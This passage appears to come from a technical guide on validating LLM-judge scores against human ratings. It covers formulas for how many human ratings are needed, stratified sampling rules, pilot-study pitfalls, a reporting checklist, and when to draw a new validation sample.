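Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings a study needs if a judge scores every output and people rate a random subset. The aim is to estimate the average human rating of all outputs, using the doubly robust method from the previous section. Let n* be the number of ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and R² the squared correlation between judge and human. Kim's variance formula is equivalent to the earlier one for the effective number of ratings. Solved for the number of human ratings n, it gives

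n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

For n* = 200, the formula gives these numbers:

| R² | Judge scores 400 outputs | Judge scores 2,000 outputs | No limit on judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.36 | 157 | 133 | 128 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |

The last column is n*(1 − R²), a minimum that stays the same however many outputs the judge scores. Even with a good judge, scoring more outputs soon stops helping.

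These sample sizes are for estimating quality, and validating the judge may take more ratings. With 65 random ratings and a correlation of 0.84 (R² = 0.70), the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.74 to 0.90. A team that needs to know whether the judge's correlation with human ratings is above 0.80 would have to rate more outputs than the formula gives.

Kim warns that a pilot study that overestimates R² leads to too few ratings. Range widening causes this error. If the true correlation is 0.60 but the pilot leaves out the middle third of scores, the pilot's R² will be 0.45 instead of 0.36. For 2,000 judged outputs, the team would then plan 115 human ratings instead of 133 and get the precision of about 174 ratings instead of 200. A pilot on only the top half of outputs would give an R² of 0.17, and the team would plan 169 ratings, 36 more than necessary. Kim suggests planning with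 a deliberately low R² or trying a range of values.

Stratifying the sample can reduce the number of ratings further if the judge is better on some kinds of output than on others. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 in one group of 500 outputs and 0.3 in another. The smallest sample that matches the precision of 200 ratings has 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. The best sampling rate in each group is proportional to √(1 − R²), so people rate more of the outputs whose ratings the judge predicts poorly. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings. A bad split, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, would take 195 ratings to reach about the same precision.

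The savings from unequal rates are usually modest. In the cases Kim tried, they reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but were barely above 2% when the R² values were 0.6 and 0.3. The better reason to use strata is to get enough cases of each kind. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) validated its judge on 200 responses and found that most categories of harm had too few examples for separate estimates.

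Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, form strata from the judge's confidence in its own verdicts, usually three groups of equal size. They either divide the human labels in proportion to each group's size or use a rule that favours uncertain groups:

labels in a group ∝ share of outputs × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the average probability of failure that the judge's confidence implies. If p is 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 in three equal groups, 400 labels divide into about 60, 128 and 213.

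This rule measures how much the labels in a group vary, while Kim's measures how much of that variation the judge fails to predict. The two can conflict when the judge confidently passes half the outputs in a group and confidently fails the other half. Then p is 0.50 and Shen and colleagues' rule assigns that group the most labels, but Kim's rule assigns it few if the judge is right. Another problem with the confidence rule is that few people check outputs that the judge confidently but wrongly passes. Requiring a minimum number of ratings in every group protects against this.

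Shen and colleagues combined the strata with an estimator that keeps the judge's error rates within a plausible range calculated from the human labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the estimator reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% without strata and up to about 30% with strata, compared with earlier methods. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The tradeoff is a small bias, which matters more as the number of labels grows.

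Some teams can get only a handful of human ratings. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of experts in old programming languages such as COBOL and proposes SparseAlign, a framework for assessing a judge with few human labels. Arawjo's software does not combine judge scores with fewer than 15 human labels. Even with human ratings of 25 randomly chosen items, the agreement rate remains very uncertain. If the judge agrees with people on 20 of them, the 95% interval runs from 61% to 91%. That may be enough to reject a very poor judge, but not to choose between two decent ones.

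### Reporting checklist

A reader needs the following details to tell which outputs an agreement figure describes. The examples continue the plan for 10,000 outputs.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Every filter before the human ratings, and what it selected on | One filter, on the judge's own score |
| Pass rate | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| How the team chose outputs for rating | 200 at random from each side, with weights of 10 and 40 |
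| Spread of judge scores before and after filtering | Standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.94 |
| Agreement with and without weights | Correlations of 0.60 and 0.63 |
| Agreement in each stratum | 0.33 for survivors and 0.50 for rejects |
| Error rates in each stratum, with counts | Bad outputs the judge accepted and good ones it rejected, on each side of the filter |
| Human–human agreement on the same outputs | 0.80 over all outputs and 0.72 for survivors |
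| Anything left out | Ties, disputed items, excluded raters, outputs too dangerous to rate |
| Versions and dates | The generating model, the filter, and the judge with its prompt |

Measuring human–human agreement requires at least two human ratings for some of the outputs, and the same weights used to calculate judge–human agreement. It should also cover every kind of judgment the judge makes. In *PPTBench*, all three annotators passed 52 of the 200 slides, but they listed exactly the same faults for only nine of those. Good agreement on whether a slide passes would not show that a judge can find its faults.

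### When to draw a new sample

If the team rated both survivors and rejects and stored the scores, it can often evaluate a changed filter without new ratings. Suppose it loosens the cutoff from the top fifth to the top half. The new filter admits 3,000 of the 8,000 old rejects, so about 75 of the 200 rated rejects would now pass. The team can combine these with the 200 rated survivors, using the same weights, to estimate agreement under the new filter. A team that rated only survivors would have to collect new ratings.

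The old human ratings can also be used to validate a new judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can move when the judge changes even if the answers stay the same, so the old agreement figure no longer applies. But the human ratings are still valid, and running the new judge on the same outputs costs little. This doesn't work if the new judge's developers used those outputs to adjust it.

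A stronger generating model requires a new sample. Its mistakes are different and probably less obvious, and the judge may be worse at spotting them. Fiedler's biology questions showed how far a judge's error rates can differ between two models. A team should also draw a new sample after training a model on the judge's score and when its users start asking for different things.

The validation sample may also need different raters. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the term "evaluation sampling bias" for cases where the outputs or the human raters in a study differ from those in actual use. If a product's users change from programmers to schoolchildren, programmers' ratings may no longer be the right standard, even for the same answers.

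Between samples, the team can track the pass rate and the spread of judge scores on raw outputs without collecting human ratings. A sudden change in either is a good reason to check the judge against human raters again. Stable numbers are weaker evidence that the two still agree, because the judge could start to overrate a new kind of error without its scores changing much. Having people rate a small random sample every month, drawn before the filter, would eventually catch that.
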